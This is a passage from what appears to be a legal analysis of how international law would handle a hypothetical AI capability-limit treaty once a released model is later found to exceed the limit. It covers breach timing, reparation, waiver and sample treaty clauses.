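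Hungary had also argued that new environmental law prevented it from carrying out the 1977 treaty. The Court rejected this argument but did not treat the standards of 1977 as fixed. The treaty obliged both states to protect water quality and nature continuously, and the Court held that they had to consider new environmental norms when agreeing on how to do so. More generally, it held that states must take new standards into account both when they plan new activities and when they continue activities begun in the past.

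This case is probably the best authority for applying a later test procedure to an AI service that is already running. If M is a hosted model, a complaining party could cite the case to argue that State A should have re-tested M under the stricter procedure of 1 January 2029. But the International Court of Justice relied on open-ended clauses that the two states had to turn into specific duties by negotiation. It did not hold that earlier work had become wrongful because standards had risen. The case therefore supports re-testing M in 2029 but does not make M's launch in 2028 a breach.

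### What each verb would forbid

A treaty could forbid several acts involving models, and how long a breach lasts depends largely on the verb the treaty uses. The table assumes that M was over the limit throughout.

| Forbidden conduct | M as an open-weight model | M as a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Ends when training ends | Ends when training ends |
| Release | Ends once the weights are public | Ends at the launch, or lasts as long as the service, depending on how a court reads the word |
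| Transfer | Occurs again with each download | Does not occur, since users never receive the weights |
| Possess | Lasts as long as anyone covered by the ban has a copy | Lasts until the developer deletes the weights, even if the service closes earlier |
| Make available | Lasts until the developer and other hosts covered by the ban remove the weights | Lasts until the service closes |

A ban on possession creates the longest breach. Such a ban suited the Al Samoud 2 missiles because inspectors could count them and watch Iraq destroy them. After an open-weight release, State A would have to find copies of M on private computers across the country, and one missed copy would leave it in breach.

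A ban on transfer has the opposite weakness. It would cover someone who e-mails M's weights to a friend, but not a developer who lets ten million people use M through a website. A ban on development would cover neither, and if M's training ended in December 2027, the invented treaty could never have applied to that training. Fine-tuning M in 2028 might still count as new development.

The invented treaty also forbids State A to *permit* a release. A government can permit something by approving it once or by continuing to allow it. The complaining party would compare State A's standing approval of M to a law kept in force. State A could reply that the approval covers only the release, so once the release is over there is nothing left to permit.

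### Weights left on a server in State A

The complaining party has a good answer in one version of the base case, where M's weights are on a repository in State A. People download them 200,000 times in the fifteen months before the late finding, and another 100,000 times in the month after the result of 64 makes the news. State A could order the repository to remove the file but doesn't. The complaining party would say that State A is still permitting M's distribution, even if the original release is over.

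This argument relies on what State A is doing now, not on copies that nobody controls. It also passes the rough test, since State A could comply by stopping the downloads, without undoing anything. On the combination view, it may be the only way to establish a breach of the treaty's ban in the base case, because it concerns the period after the scaffold existed.

State A would answer that nobody can release something that has been public for fifteen months. It could also cite the Commission's example of published information. If foreign sites already offer M to anyone, taking down one copy achieves almost nothing.

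But the Commission wrote only that such a breach would "not necessarily" continue. It left open whether publication has defeated the obligation's purpose, which depends on the facts. If M's files are so large that few sites host them, and most new users get them from State A's repository, the limit can still serve its purpose.

If a treaty banned making models available, the complaining party should win. Under the invented treaty, State A has the better reading of "release", though a court that gave more weight to the treaty's purpose could disagree. Even if it did, the continuing breach would cover only distribution that State A could prevent, and it would end when the file was taken down. Copies people had already made would be lasting effects under Article 14(1). A repository in State B would be State B's responsibility.

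### When many acts make one breach

Article 15 covers breaches made up of a series of acts, but it would treat 300,000 downloads as a single breach only if the treaty obligation defines the whole series as the wrong. Apartheid is an example, because it is a system and differs in kind from individual acts of discrimination. If each act is wrongful by itself, repeating it normally produces many breaches of the same kind. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that a practice of mistreating detainees was an accumulation of breaches, not a separate breach.

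The invented treaty covers individual releases, so Article 15 does not apply to M's downloads or to State A's record of clearing other models. A treaty could instead forbid a party to *repeatedly* permit over-limit releases, defining that as five or more such releases. That would address the problem from the previous section, where a government took reasonable care with each model but was fairly sure to put some over-limit models into circulation.

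Suppose State A permitted such releases in February, April, June, August and October 2028. The breach would occur in October, with the fifth release, but under Article 15 it would extend back to February. If the first release had been in November 2027, only the four releases after the treaty entered into force would count, and there would be no breach yet. A court could still use the 2027 release as evidence of State A's intentions.

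### Three possible start dates for the hosted model

In the third variant, M runs only on its developer's servers. Suppose the service opens on 1 March 2028, the researchers publish their result on 1 June 2029, and the developer ends access on 1 August 2029. Suppose also that 30 days is a reasonable time for State A to check the result and act on it. For the table, suppose that permitting a release includes permitting continued access.

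| Start of the breach | Basis | Length by 1 August 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028, the release | Plain ban, on the weights view | 518 days |
| 1 June 2029, the late finding | Plain ban, on the combination view, or a ban on *knowingly* permitting access | 61 days |
| 1 July 2029, the end of the time to react | Duty to take all appropriate measures | 31 days |

#### The release

On the weights view, M could solve 64 tasks from the start, so State A permitted access to an over-limit model on every day of the service. Nobody could have shown this during the first 457 days, but a plain ban makes no exception for that, for the reasons given in the previous section.

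#### The late finding

On the combination view, the breach begins when M and a working scaffold first exist together. Strictly, this is the day the scaffold first worked, which may have been weeks before the researchers published anything. Under a knowledge clause, the breach instead begins when State A learns of the result. If the researchers had told State A's cyber agency on 20 May 2029, the breach would have begun that day.

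On the combination view, the breach can also stop and start again. If the developer blocked the scaffold by limiting how many attempts a user can make, the version of M available to users would fall back under the limit. If somebody got round the block in July, a new breach would begin. On the weights view, the block would make no difference unless the treaty defined the "model" as the service that users can reach.

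#### The end of the time to react

Under a diligence clause, the late finding obliges State A to act but does not immediately put it in breach. State A needs some time to repeat the test, check whether the treaty's tasks had leaked, and hear from the developer.

Switching the service off takes minutes, so almost all of the 30 days would be for checking the result. Thirty days may be too long if M can help someone make a pathogen, because State A could suspend access during the check and restore it if the result proved wrong. But if the developer had withdrawn M on 20 June, State A would probably not have breached a diligence clause.

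#### Where the two views agree

The invented treaty contains a plain ban, so State A cannot count on any time to react. The breach began on 1 March 2028 under the weights view, or on 1 June 2029 under the combination view. Under either view, State A was in breach after 1 June 2029, because M and the scaffold both existed by then and State A was permitting access to a model that could solve 64 tasks. A court could therefore find a breach from that date without deciding whether the ability had been in M's weights all along. That question is harder to avoid after an open-weight release, unless the court accepts the argument about the repository.

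The date a breach begins also matters to states that want to retaliate. In May 1992 Hungary announced it was ending the 1977 treaty because of Czechoslovakia's works on the canal. The International Court of Justice held that this was premature, since the diversion was still five months away. If State B suspended its own obligations towards State A on 10 June 2029, and a court later held that the breach began on 1 July, State B could turn out to have broken the treaty first.

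### A service that opened before the treaty

In the first variant, the developer released M on 1 November 2027. If M is also a hosted model, it is still running when the treaty enters into force on 1 January 2028.

The treaty can cover the service without breaking the rules on non-retroactivity. The Commission accepts that conduct that began before an obligation existed can become a breach if it continues after the obligation binds the state. The UN Human Rights Committee applied this idea in *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981). Sandra Lovelace had lost her legal status as a member of an Indian group when she married in 1970, and Canada accepted the Committee's jurisdiction only in 1976. The Committee could not judge her loss of status, but it could judge the law's continuing effect, and it found that the law was still preventing her from exercising her rights as a member of a minority.

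A court could likewise ignore M's launch in November and look only at the service in January. State A's remaining defence would rest on the word "release". M was launched once, before the treaty, and the drafters could have written "make available" if they had wanted to cover existing services. If "release" did cover them, a state could be in breach from the first minute of 2028 because of a service that had been lawful a minute earlier.

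The complaining party could answer that State A knew the date in advance and could have had the service closed in December. It could add that, if only the launch counts, developers could have spent the last week of 2027 opening a service for every model they had, then kept them all running indefinitely.

The complaining party's argument seems slightly better, because launching a hosted model, unlike publishing weights, does little by itself. Users can do only what the service continues to allow, so a ban that covered the launch but not the service would miss most of what makes a hosted model dangerous.

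If a court accepted this, the treaty would cover M from 1 January 2028. The breach might begin later, because on the combination view M was not over the limit until June 2029. In either case, the 61 days of service in 2027 would not count towards the breach. A court could consider them as background but could not award compensation for them, which is how courts treat time a prisoner spent in custody before a human rights treaty took effect.

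State A's narrow reading might also protect it only briefly. Developers often update hosted models, and if this developer had replaced M with a new version in April 2028, the replacement would have been a new release under the treaty.

### Retroactivity by another door?

State A might object that all this makes its protection against retroactivity worthless, because a party barred from bringing a claim about an old act could call the act "continuing" and bring the same claim again. Riphagen's point that every act takes time strengthens this objection, since it leaves courts no natural boundary between finished and continuing acts. Six judges dissented in *Loizidou*, which shows how easily a court could classify such an act either way.

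For a hosted model, the objection is mostly wrong, because State A can end access to the model. If State A answers only for access it allows after the treaty takes effect, it isn't punished for what it allowed earlier, just as a shopkeeper who has to stop selling a product on 1 January isn't punished for selling it in December. Courts can also stop complainants from reviving very old disputes. In *Varnava v. Turkey* (2009), a case about people who had disappeared, the European Court of Human Rights held that applicants can't wait indefinitely to complain, even about a continuing breach.

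The objection is much stronger for an open-weight release from before the treaty. If a court held that State A was in continuing breach from 1 January 2028 just because copies of M were still in circulation, it would in effect be applying the treaty retroactively. State A would be breaking a rule it had no way to obey, because of something it had lawfully permitted in 2027. In *Phosphates in Morocco*, the Permanent Court of International Justice explained that France had limited its consent partly to avoid lawsuits over conduct from a time when it could not foresee them. The same concern supports a strict reading of paragraph 1 of Article 14, under which the survival of the copies is an effect of the release rather than part of it.

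The 457 days before the late finding are harder to classify. The treaty was in force throughout, so treating them as days of breach would not apply new law to old conduct. State A could have ended access on any of those days, but it is hard to argue that it should have when nobody knew M was over the limit. A court troubled by this could limit its finding of breach to the period after 1 June 2029, which would leave undecided whether State A owed anything for harm M had done before that date.

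## What must a state do once the late finding is confirmed?

Suppose that by July 2029 two other laboratories have run Model M in the new scaffold, confirmed the score of 64 and ruled out leaked tasks. State A's obligations are then much clearer if the release was a breach than if it was lawful.

The Articles on State Responsibility require a state that has committed a breach to stop any continuing wrongful conduct and repair the injury. They do not cover lawful conduct, so if the release was lawful, any duty State A has after the finding needs its own basis in the treaty or in general law. With a hosted model, the state's conduct can be partly lawful and partly wrongful. If only the access that State A allowed after 1 June 2029 was wrongful, State A must end that access and repair the injury it caused, but it owes nothing under the Articles for the fifteen months before.

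### Ending access

Article 30 requires a state to stop a wrongful act that is continuing. The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal added that the broken rule must still be in force, which is why France did not have to send its agents back to Hao after the three years ended. The invented treaty has no end date, so if M is hosted, State A would have to keep it closed for as long as allowing access to it remained a breach.

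State A must stop the violation without waiting for a complaint. In a draft commentary, the International Law Commission (1993) reasoned that an injured state may be under pressure to keep quiet, and that a violation left to continue can damage the rule itself. State A must also stop even if doing so is expensive. If M earned its developer $2 billion a year and closing it would spare other states only $1 million of harm, State A could use those figures to resist some forms of reparation, but not the duty to stop.

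Paying compensation does not entitle State A to continue the breach. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 29. Continued duty of performance*, a state that has ended a breach and made full reparation must still perform the obligation it broke.

Other parties may also want a promise about the next model. Article 30 requires assurances or guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require". In *LaGrand* (2001), Germany sought such an assurance because American authorities had not told two German prisoners of their right to consular help. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had met the request for a general assurance by committing to a set of preventive measures. State A could likewise commit to re-testing every hosted model each quarter. It could not honestly guarantee that no model it clears will ever exceed the limit, and the Court recognised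 that a state may be unable to give a firm guarantee.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Reparation deals with the injury already done. The classic standard comes from the *Factory at Chorzów* judgment of 1928, about a German-owned factory that Poland had seized. Reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act".

Restitution comes first because it restores the situation that existed before the breach. For an open-weight M, that would mean recalling every copy of the weights held outside the developer. This is materially impossible, so Article 35 does not require it.

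This does not release State A completely. Article 35 requires restitution "to the extent" that it is possible, so State A may still have to revoke its clearance and remove the file from a repository it controls. According to the commentary in the United Nations collection, legal or practical difficulties alone do not make restitution impossible, so State A could not refuse to act just because its own law gives the ministry no power over websites.

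Article 35 also excludes restitution whose burden is out of all proportion to its benefit. Searching the homes of 300,000 people who downloaded M would probably fail that test while foreign sites still offered the file. In *Forests of Central Rhodopia*, the arbitrator refused to order Bulgaria to return forests partly because third parties had since acquired rights in them. The people who downloaded M are third parties too, and most of them did so lawfully and had no reason to expect a dispute.

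#### Paying for the clean-up

Where restitution fails, the state must rely more on compensation. Compensation covers damage that can be valued in money, including reasonable spending to prevent or limit further damage.

A useful comparison is Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over Canada in January 1978. Canada claimed the costs of finding, removing and testing the debris, but only those that were reasonable, proximately caused by the crash and calculable with reasonable certainty. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without admitting responsibility.

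If M can break into hospital networks, State B's emergency repairs to its hospitals would be a similar expense, but the salaries of officials who would have been at work anyway might not be. In the *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* case, about an oil tanker that Guinea had wrongfully arrested, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to compensate the ship's flag state for its officials' time, because dealing with such an arrest was part of their normal work.

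Claims for losses from actual attacks would be harder to prove. Suppose a gang uses M to shut down hospitals in State B, costing the hospitals $40 million. State B has to show that the breach caused the loss. If the gang could have used another public model with the same ability, the attack might have happened without M. If the attack needed only skills that models well under the limit have, the loss is outside the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

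A court may also ask whether the loss was foreseeable, so State A's ignorance could matter even if it was no defence to the breach. Under the plain ban, a court that adopted the weights view could hold that State A broke the treaty on 1 March 2028 and still refuse compensation for attacks that nobody could have foreseen before June 2029. The court would not have to refuse, because courts have no single test of causation and the commentary lists foreseeability as one of several, but refusing would be a sensible way to soften a strict rule without rewriting it.

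The gang's guilt would not by itself reduce State A's share. In *Corfu Channel*, Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the British ships.

#### When nobody has been hurt

State B can claim reparation even if no attack has happened, unless the treaty requires actual damage. The commentary gives the example of emissions above an agreed limit, where the harm may be distant or uncertain but the parties still wanted a firm commitment.

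There would be little to compensate, so the likely remedy is satisfaction. Under Article 37, satisfaction can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret, an apology or another suitable measure, as long as it is neither disproportionate nor humiliating. A court's declaration that State A broke the treaty may be enough. An inquiry into why the official test missed 33 tasks would probably be more useful to the other parties than an apology.

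The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal also recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund for friendly relations with New Zealand. A fund for defences against M would be more practical here, but State A would have to agree to it unless the payment counted as compensation for proven costs.

### Ignorance as force majeure

State A may plead force majeure to avoid these obligations. The plea is weak because State A could have refused to clear M, and the drafting history of Article 23 weakens it further.

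The Commission's 1980 draft covered cases where an irresistible force or an unforeseen external event made it materially impossible for a state to comply with an obligation, or to "know that its conduct was not in conformity" with it. The 2001 text keeps impossibility of performance but omits impossibility of knowledge.

In the base case, State A would have had an arguable defence under the 1980 wording, but it would still have had to name an *event* that kept it from knowing. The invention of the scaffold instead gave State A knowledge it had lacked.

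Under the present wording, the accepted cases involve a loss of control, such as a storm that forces a military aircraft into foreign airspace. But State A acted freely when it cleared M, on information that proved incomplete. The commentary also excludes situations caused by a state's own neglect, even if the injury was accidental, so it would exclude the missed-technique variant too if State A's testers had been careless.

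State A might have more success with a narrower plea. If the treaty required parties to recall any model later found over the limit, and State A could not recall copies held abroad, performance would be materially impossible. The complaining party would answer that State A had created the impossibility by allowing the weights to be published. Article 23 bars the plea when the situation is due to the state's own conduct, though the commentary makes some allowance for a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith. That allowance probably would not help State A, which knew that people copy published files even if it was unaware of M's ability.

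### Duties after a lawful release

If the release was lawful, State A owes no reparation for it. According to the general commentary in the United Nations collection, a state has to compensate for a lawful activity, or restore the earlier situation after one, only if a separate rule requires it. The finding of June 2029 does not create such a rule.

General law may still require State A to act on what it now knows. *Corfu Channel* supports a duty to warn, and the International Court of Justice also held there that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, which the climate opinion discusses, also supports requiring State A to act. These rules are untested for AI models. They also depend on danger rather than scores, so a jump from 31 to 64 on the treaty's 100 tasks would trigger none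 of them if those tasks were office work.

| Step | Basis in general law | What would need a treaty clause |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other states | Fairly strong, if State A knows of a serious danger to them | Reporting every score of 50 or more, dangerous or not |
| Withdraw a hosted M | Arguable, if lesser measures cannot prevent serious harm abroad | Withdrawal because of the score alone |
| Stop downloads from servers in State A | Arguable, if this would still reduce such harm | Removal even when many other sites offer the file |
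| Recall existing copies | Very weak | Any duty to search for copies or ask other states to delete them |
| Pay for harm from the lawful release | None in general | Liability without a breach |

If M is hosted, the invented treaty may already provide a basis for withdrawing it, provided that "permit the release" includes permitting continued access. State A's duties to take the other steps would depend on how dangerous M is and what State A can still do about it.

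A warning can itself create danger if State A publishes the scaffold along with the score, because that would give the method to people who did not yet have it. In *Corfu Channel*, ships needed to know where the danger was, and a warning about M could meet the same need by naming the model, the type of attack and the systems at risk. State A could give the working details privately to the governments that need them.

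Liability without a breach exists in other fields. The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects makes a launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault, even though launching satellites is lawful. Canada relied on both the convention and general law in its Cosmos 954 claim. The invented treaty has no equivalent provision, and a court could not add one just because the result would seem fair.

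### A judgment that M was under the limit

A late finding can also contradict a court's judgment. Suppose State B had sued in April 2028 and the International Court of Justice had ruled unusually quickly, holding on 1 March 2029 that M was under the limit on the day of release, but M then scored 64 three months later.

The judgment is final, but Article 61 of the Court's Statute allows revision if a party discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew when the Court gave judgment, provided the party's ignorance was not due to negligence. The party must apply within six months of discovering the fact and within ten years of the judgment. State B would have until 1 December 2029 if the six months began with the researchers' publication, and it would be unwise to assume that they began only when other laboratories confirmed the result. A party could not reopen the case over a scaffold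 invented in 2040, because the ten-year limit would have passed.

The fact must also have existed when the judgment was given. Yugoslavia asked the Court to revise a 1996 judgment in the genocide case brought by Bosnia, relying on its own admission to the United Nations in 2000. In 2003 the Court held that an event that occurs years after a judgment is not a new fact under Article 61, whatever its legal consequences.

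Whether State B has a new fact depends on the disputed question of where M's ability lies. On the weights view, M could already solve 64 tasks in March 2029 and nobody knew it, so State B has a new fact. On the combination view, the ability arose in June, after the judgment, so the application fails.

In the missed-technique variant, the fact is old enough on either view, but State B has to explain why it missed the technique. When Tunisia asked the Court to revise a 1982 judgment on its continental shelf boundary with Libya, it relied on the coordinates of a Libyan oil concession. The Court held in 1985 that Tunisia could have obtained them earlier with normal diligence. State B could likewise have downloaded M and tried a technique that was already public.

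The new score must also be decisive. If the Court had ruled for State A because its testing was careful by the standards of 2028, a result from 2029 would not affect that reasoning. The Court does not appear to have admitted any application for revision, so State B's prospects would be poor even with a good case.

However, the judgment would bind only the parties to the case, so State D could still bring its own claim. State B could also complain about access that State A allowed after the judgment, because the Court would not have ruled on that conduct.

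### Losing a claim by waiver or silence

Suppose that in April 2028 State B had told State A, "We accept that M's release complied with the treaty." After the late finding, State A might argue that State B had waived its claim.

Under Article 45 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a valid waiver ends an injured state's right to invoke responsibility. But a material factual error can make a waiver invalid, particularly if the responsible state misrepresented the facts. State B made its statement because it believed the score of 31, so it could argue that the waiver does not cover a model that solves 64. A settlement of all claims over M, "including claims based on later test results", would be much harder for State B to set aside, because it would have accepted the risk of being wrong.

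The statement must also be clear. In *Nauru v. Australia* (1992), Nauru complained that phosphate mining before its independence had ruined much of the island, and that Australia had failed to restore the land. Australia argued that the Nauruan authorities had given up the claim in an agreement and in statements made around independence. The International Court of Justice found no "clear and unequivocal waiver". It would therefore not be enough for State B to say that it "notes" M's clearance.

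Australia also objected that Nauru, independent since 1968, had waited until 1989 to sue. The Court accepted that delay can make a claim inadmissible but said that international law sets no fixed time limit. Nauru had raised the matter in earlier talks, and the Court let its claim proceed. Australia later settled for an amount corresponding to the full claim.

State B's silence before June 2029 is poor evidence of acquiescence, because it had no reason to complain about a model with a score of 31. Its silence afterwards could count against it. The commentary gives most weight to whether the delay harmed the other side, as it would if State A reasonably thought the matter closed and let its developer delete the test records. State B can avoid most of this risk by sending a written claim soon after the finding. In a 1903 arbitration, a claim survived a 31-year delay because the claimant's side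 had given notice immediately after the injury.

One party cannot waive the other parties' claims. If a capability limit works like a disarmament treaty, a breach injures all the other parties. Each of them can demand that State A stop and can claim compensation for its own losses, even if State B has settled.

### Whether the treaty survives

#### M on a list of permitted models

Suppose that on 1 February 2028 the parties had adopted a binding annex of models that any party may release, and had included M because it had scored 31. State B now wants to withdraw its consent to that entry.

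Article 48 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to invoke an error about a fact it assumed to exist when the parties concluded the treaty, if that fact was an essential basis of its consent. On the weights view there was such an error, because M could already solve 64 tasks. On the combination view the parties were right about M at the time, and the technology changed later.

State B would have trouble relying on error even on the weights view. A state may not do so if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible mistake, and anyone negotiating in 2028 knew that a test score is only a lower bound. Even if State B succeeded, the release would not become wrongful just because the treaty was invalid, since Article 69 protects acts performed in good faith before a party invoked the invalidity. The parties would do better to agree to take M off the list.

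#### Suspending the treaty after a breach

If the release was a breach, other parties may want to suspend their own obligations. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The limit is such a provision, so even an accidental release over it might be a material breach.

A material breach does not end the treaty automatically. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had both broken their treaty, and the International Court of Justice held that it was still in force. When a treaty has several parties, the others can suspend or end it if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty in relation to State A. Any other party can suspend it for itself only if the treaty is of a kind in which a material breach by one party radically changes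 every party's position. Releasing one model that is 14 tasks over the limit might not have that effect, but ten such releases could.

The Vienna Convention also requires at least three months' notice before suspension, except in cases of special urgency, and the parties must seek a peaceful settlement if State A objects. Suspension would be an odd response to M because it would free State B to release its own over-limit models. It would not cancel any reparation State A already owed.

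#### When old models keep crossing the limit

State A may itself want to leave the treaty. Suppose that by 2030 better scaffolds have raised nine out of ten models on its market above the limit of 50. State A could invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and argue that this is a fundamental change of circumstances.

A state pleading a fundamental change of circumstances would have to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Hungary failed this test in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, where it cited the end of communism, the project's declining economic value, and new environmental knowledge and law. The Court held that these changes did not radically transform what remained to be done, and that new environmental knowledge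 was not completely unforeseen. It added that the stability of treaties requires courts to accept the plea only in exceptional cases.

State A has a stronger argument than Hungary did that its obligations have changed, since a limit that once stopped a few models would now stop nearly all of them. Its argument that the change was unforeseen is weaker than Hungary's, because researchers had published results showing large gains from unchanged models years before the treaty entered into force. Article 62 concerns obligations still to be performed, so even a successful plea could not excuse a breach in March 2028.

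## How could a treaty settle the question in advance?

Most of the disputes about Model M arise because the hypothetical treaty uses the word "able" without saying who must get the result out of the model, by what means or by when. A clearer treaty could have settled who bears the risk of a late finding, even though State A still could not have known in March 2028 what M would do in 2029. The sample clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any existing treaty.

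### Limiting training instead of ability

The parties could limit something that no later discovery can change, such as the number of operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty that does this. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and puts runs above 10^22 under international monitoring.

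M's developer trained M lawfully if it used 8 × 10^23 operations with the inspectors' approval, whatever M later turns out to do, and unlawfully if it used 3 × 10^24, even if M never solves more than 31 tasks.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) studies how states might relax or leave such an agreement, and also favours limits on computing. Finke thinks a capability limit could capture the danger directly, and so might never need relaxing. But nobody has yet specified capability levels that withstand deliberate attempts to get round them.

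The drawback of a computing limit is that it can let models like M through. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations in 2028 would take 5 × 10^23 in 2030, which is below the banned level. Their draft would restrict research into AI methods to slow this decline.

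The draft also lets an international technical body test models, and the results inform decisions about whether to revise the thresholds. The notes to this article describe a case very like M's, in which a new prompting method makes an old AI perform much better on an important test. But the draft forbids training *runs*, so a lower threshold would most naturally cover only later runs, and people could go on using M.

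### Fixing the test or the tester

Parties that still want a capability limit could tie it to one version of the test:

> *A model is over the limit if it solves 50 or more of the agreed tasks under Test Procedure 1.0. A later version applies only to models released after its adoption.*

State A then knows on the day of release whether the model complies, and results from later procedures do not count against it. But developers with money at stake will optimize their models to pass the test. Finke expects this problem with any fixed condition that companies profit from meeting.

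Another option is to define "able" by an actor's resources and time, the approach Goemans and colleagues describe:

> *A model is able to solve a task if five skilled engineers, using up to 10^22 operations of computing and any method public on the day of release, could get it to do so within 90 days.*

This counts the missed technique but leaves out the scaffold of 2029. The clause states the budget in operations because computing tends to get cheaper. If the budget were $500,000 instead, it would buy more attempts in 2030 than in 2028, and the limit would become stricter without an amendment.

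Showing what five engineers *could* do is harder than running a fixed test. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The experiment tested safeguards, not ability, but M's official testers could fall short of the public in the same way. Under this clause, an official score would be evidence of what the engineers could do, which another party could challenge.

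### A safe harbour for models that passed

A safe harbour protects a state that followed a stated procedure, even if the result was bad:

> *A party is not responsible for releasing a model that passed the test procedure then in force, if its testers followed the procedure in good faith and disclosed every result they knew of.*

A safe harbour has a different legal effect from a fixed test. Under a fixed test, M never goes over the limit, so duties concerning over-limit models never apply to it. Under a safe harbour, the June 2029 result can put M over the limit, but State A is still not responsible for releasing it. The parties can therefore add duties to warn others or to close a hosted service. They should also say when the protection ends, because otherwise State A could argue that it covers a hosted M for as long as the service runs.

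EU law offers similar protection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity" for companies that sign the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of likely misusers. A company therefore has to keep up with new techniques to keep its protection. If the parties wrote the same condition into their treaty, State A could lose its safe harbour in the missed-technique variant.

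One objection is that no test deserves this much trust. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A safe harbour only settles who is responsible for a wrong result, so it does not have to certify M as safe. But in giving up a claim, the other parties would be relying on a method that its own practitioners consider immature.

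They would be giving up even more if a regulator's silence counted as a pass, because the safe harbour could then protect a release that nobody had examined. Under *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, one version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's training article, a proposed training run counts as approved if the international authority does not respond within 30 days, although the authority can extend the period. In Scher and colleagues' version, American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing.

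### A margin below the limit

The parties could also require an official score well below 50:

> *A party shall not permit the open-weight release of a model that solves more than 35 tasks in the official test, or the hosted release of one that solves more than 45.*

The advantage is that State A can check a model against these release lines before permitting a release. Permitting the open-weight release of a model that scored 38 would be a breach even if the model never reached 50, and nobody would have to decide where its ability came from.

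M would still have passed, with a score of 31. To stop every model that might later solve 33 more tasks, as M did, the parties would have to refuse any model that solves 17 or more. A margin that large would keep many harmless models off the market.

Scher and colleagues set their computing limit at about a third of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of its time, partly to leave a margin for better methods. If the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold a year, that margin lasts about a year.

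Forecasts could help to set the margin. Goemans and colleagues consider them most promising for capability gains from extra computing at the time of use, where researchers have begun to find regular patterns. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. A margin can therefore allow more reliably for a model being given fifty attempts at a task instead of one than for a kind of scaffold that nobody has built yet.

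### Looking again after release

A duty to re-test might read:

> *Each party shall re-test the models it has cleared once a year, and within 60 days after the technical body lists a new elicitation method.*

The body can list new methods only after someone notices them. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch code repositories, social media and public rankings of AI agents. A developer's safety framework hosted by METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, already sets trigger points for new tests during both development and deployment.

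Re-testing everything would soon become expensive. If State A cleared 20 models a year, it would have 100 to watch after five years. Twelve listed methods a year would then require 1,200 re-tests, on top of the 100 annual ones. State A could save money by starting with the models closest to the limit, but M, at 31, would not have been among the first.

For an open-weight M, the main benefit of re-testing would be an earlier warning.

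#### When the time for giving notice begins

Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, a company has two weeks to notify the European Commission that its model meets the condition for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will.

This wording works well for computing thresholds. As *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains, companies plan training and allocate computing in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether a model will reach the threshold. The same wording could produce an absurd result in a capability treaty. On the weights view, M met the condition on the day of its release, so State A's notice would have been due on 15 March 2028, almost fifteen months before anyone knew there was anything to report.

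A notice duty for late findings should therefore start with knowledge:

> *A party that learns of credible evidence that a released model can exceed the limit shall notify the other parties within 14 days. A notice is not an admission of breach.*

State A would have until 15 June 2029 if it learned of M's new score on the day the researchers published it. Scher and colleagues' draft also starts the duty at discovery. A party that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report it and, if it is still under way, halt it. Closing a hosted M would be the equivalent of halting a run, but there is no equivalent for an open-weight M.

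#### Changing a model's status without finding a breach

The EU procedure also provides directly for late findings. The European Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the Commission, its criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

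A designation gives the company new duties without declaring the release unlawful. If a treaty body could designate M as over the limit in July 2029, State A would have to act from then on. The dispute between the weights view and the combination view would still matter for compensation, but not for those duties.

#### A duty concerning the scaffold

The parties could also regulate the second publication, the one that brought M to 64. Goemans and colleagues argue that when a system adds a lot to the abilities of the model it is built on, its provider is well placed to take some responsibility. A treaty could require parties to ban the publication of a scaffold that its builder knows will take an open-weight model over the limit. This fits the combination view well because it covers the act that completed the dangerous combination. But it would also give researchers a reason to keep quiet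 about such a scaffold, and it would not affect a criminal who built the same one and had no plans to publish it.

### Models released before the treaty

The AI Act treats older products in three ways. According to the European Commission (2025), general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Older high-risk systems generally come under the Act only if someone significantly modifies them. The Act's prohibitions on certain uses of AI apply to systems of any age.

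Scher and colleagues mostly accept that older models will stay in use. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. Their draft therefore limits further training of such models to 10^23 operations and does not try to recall them.

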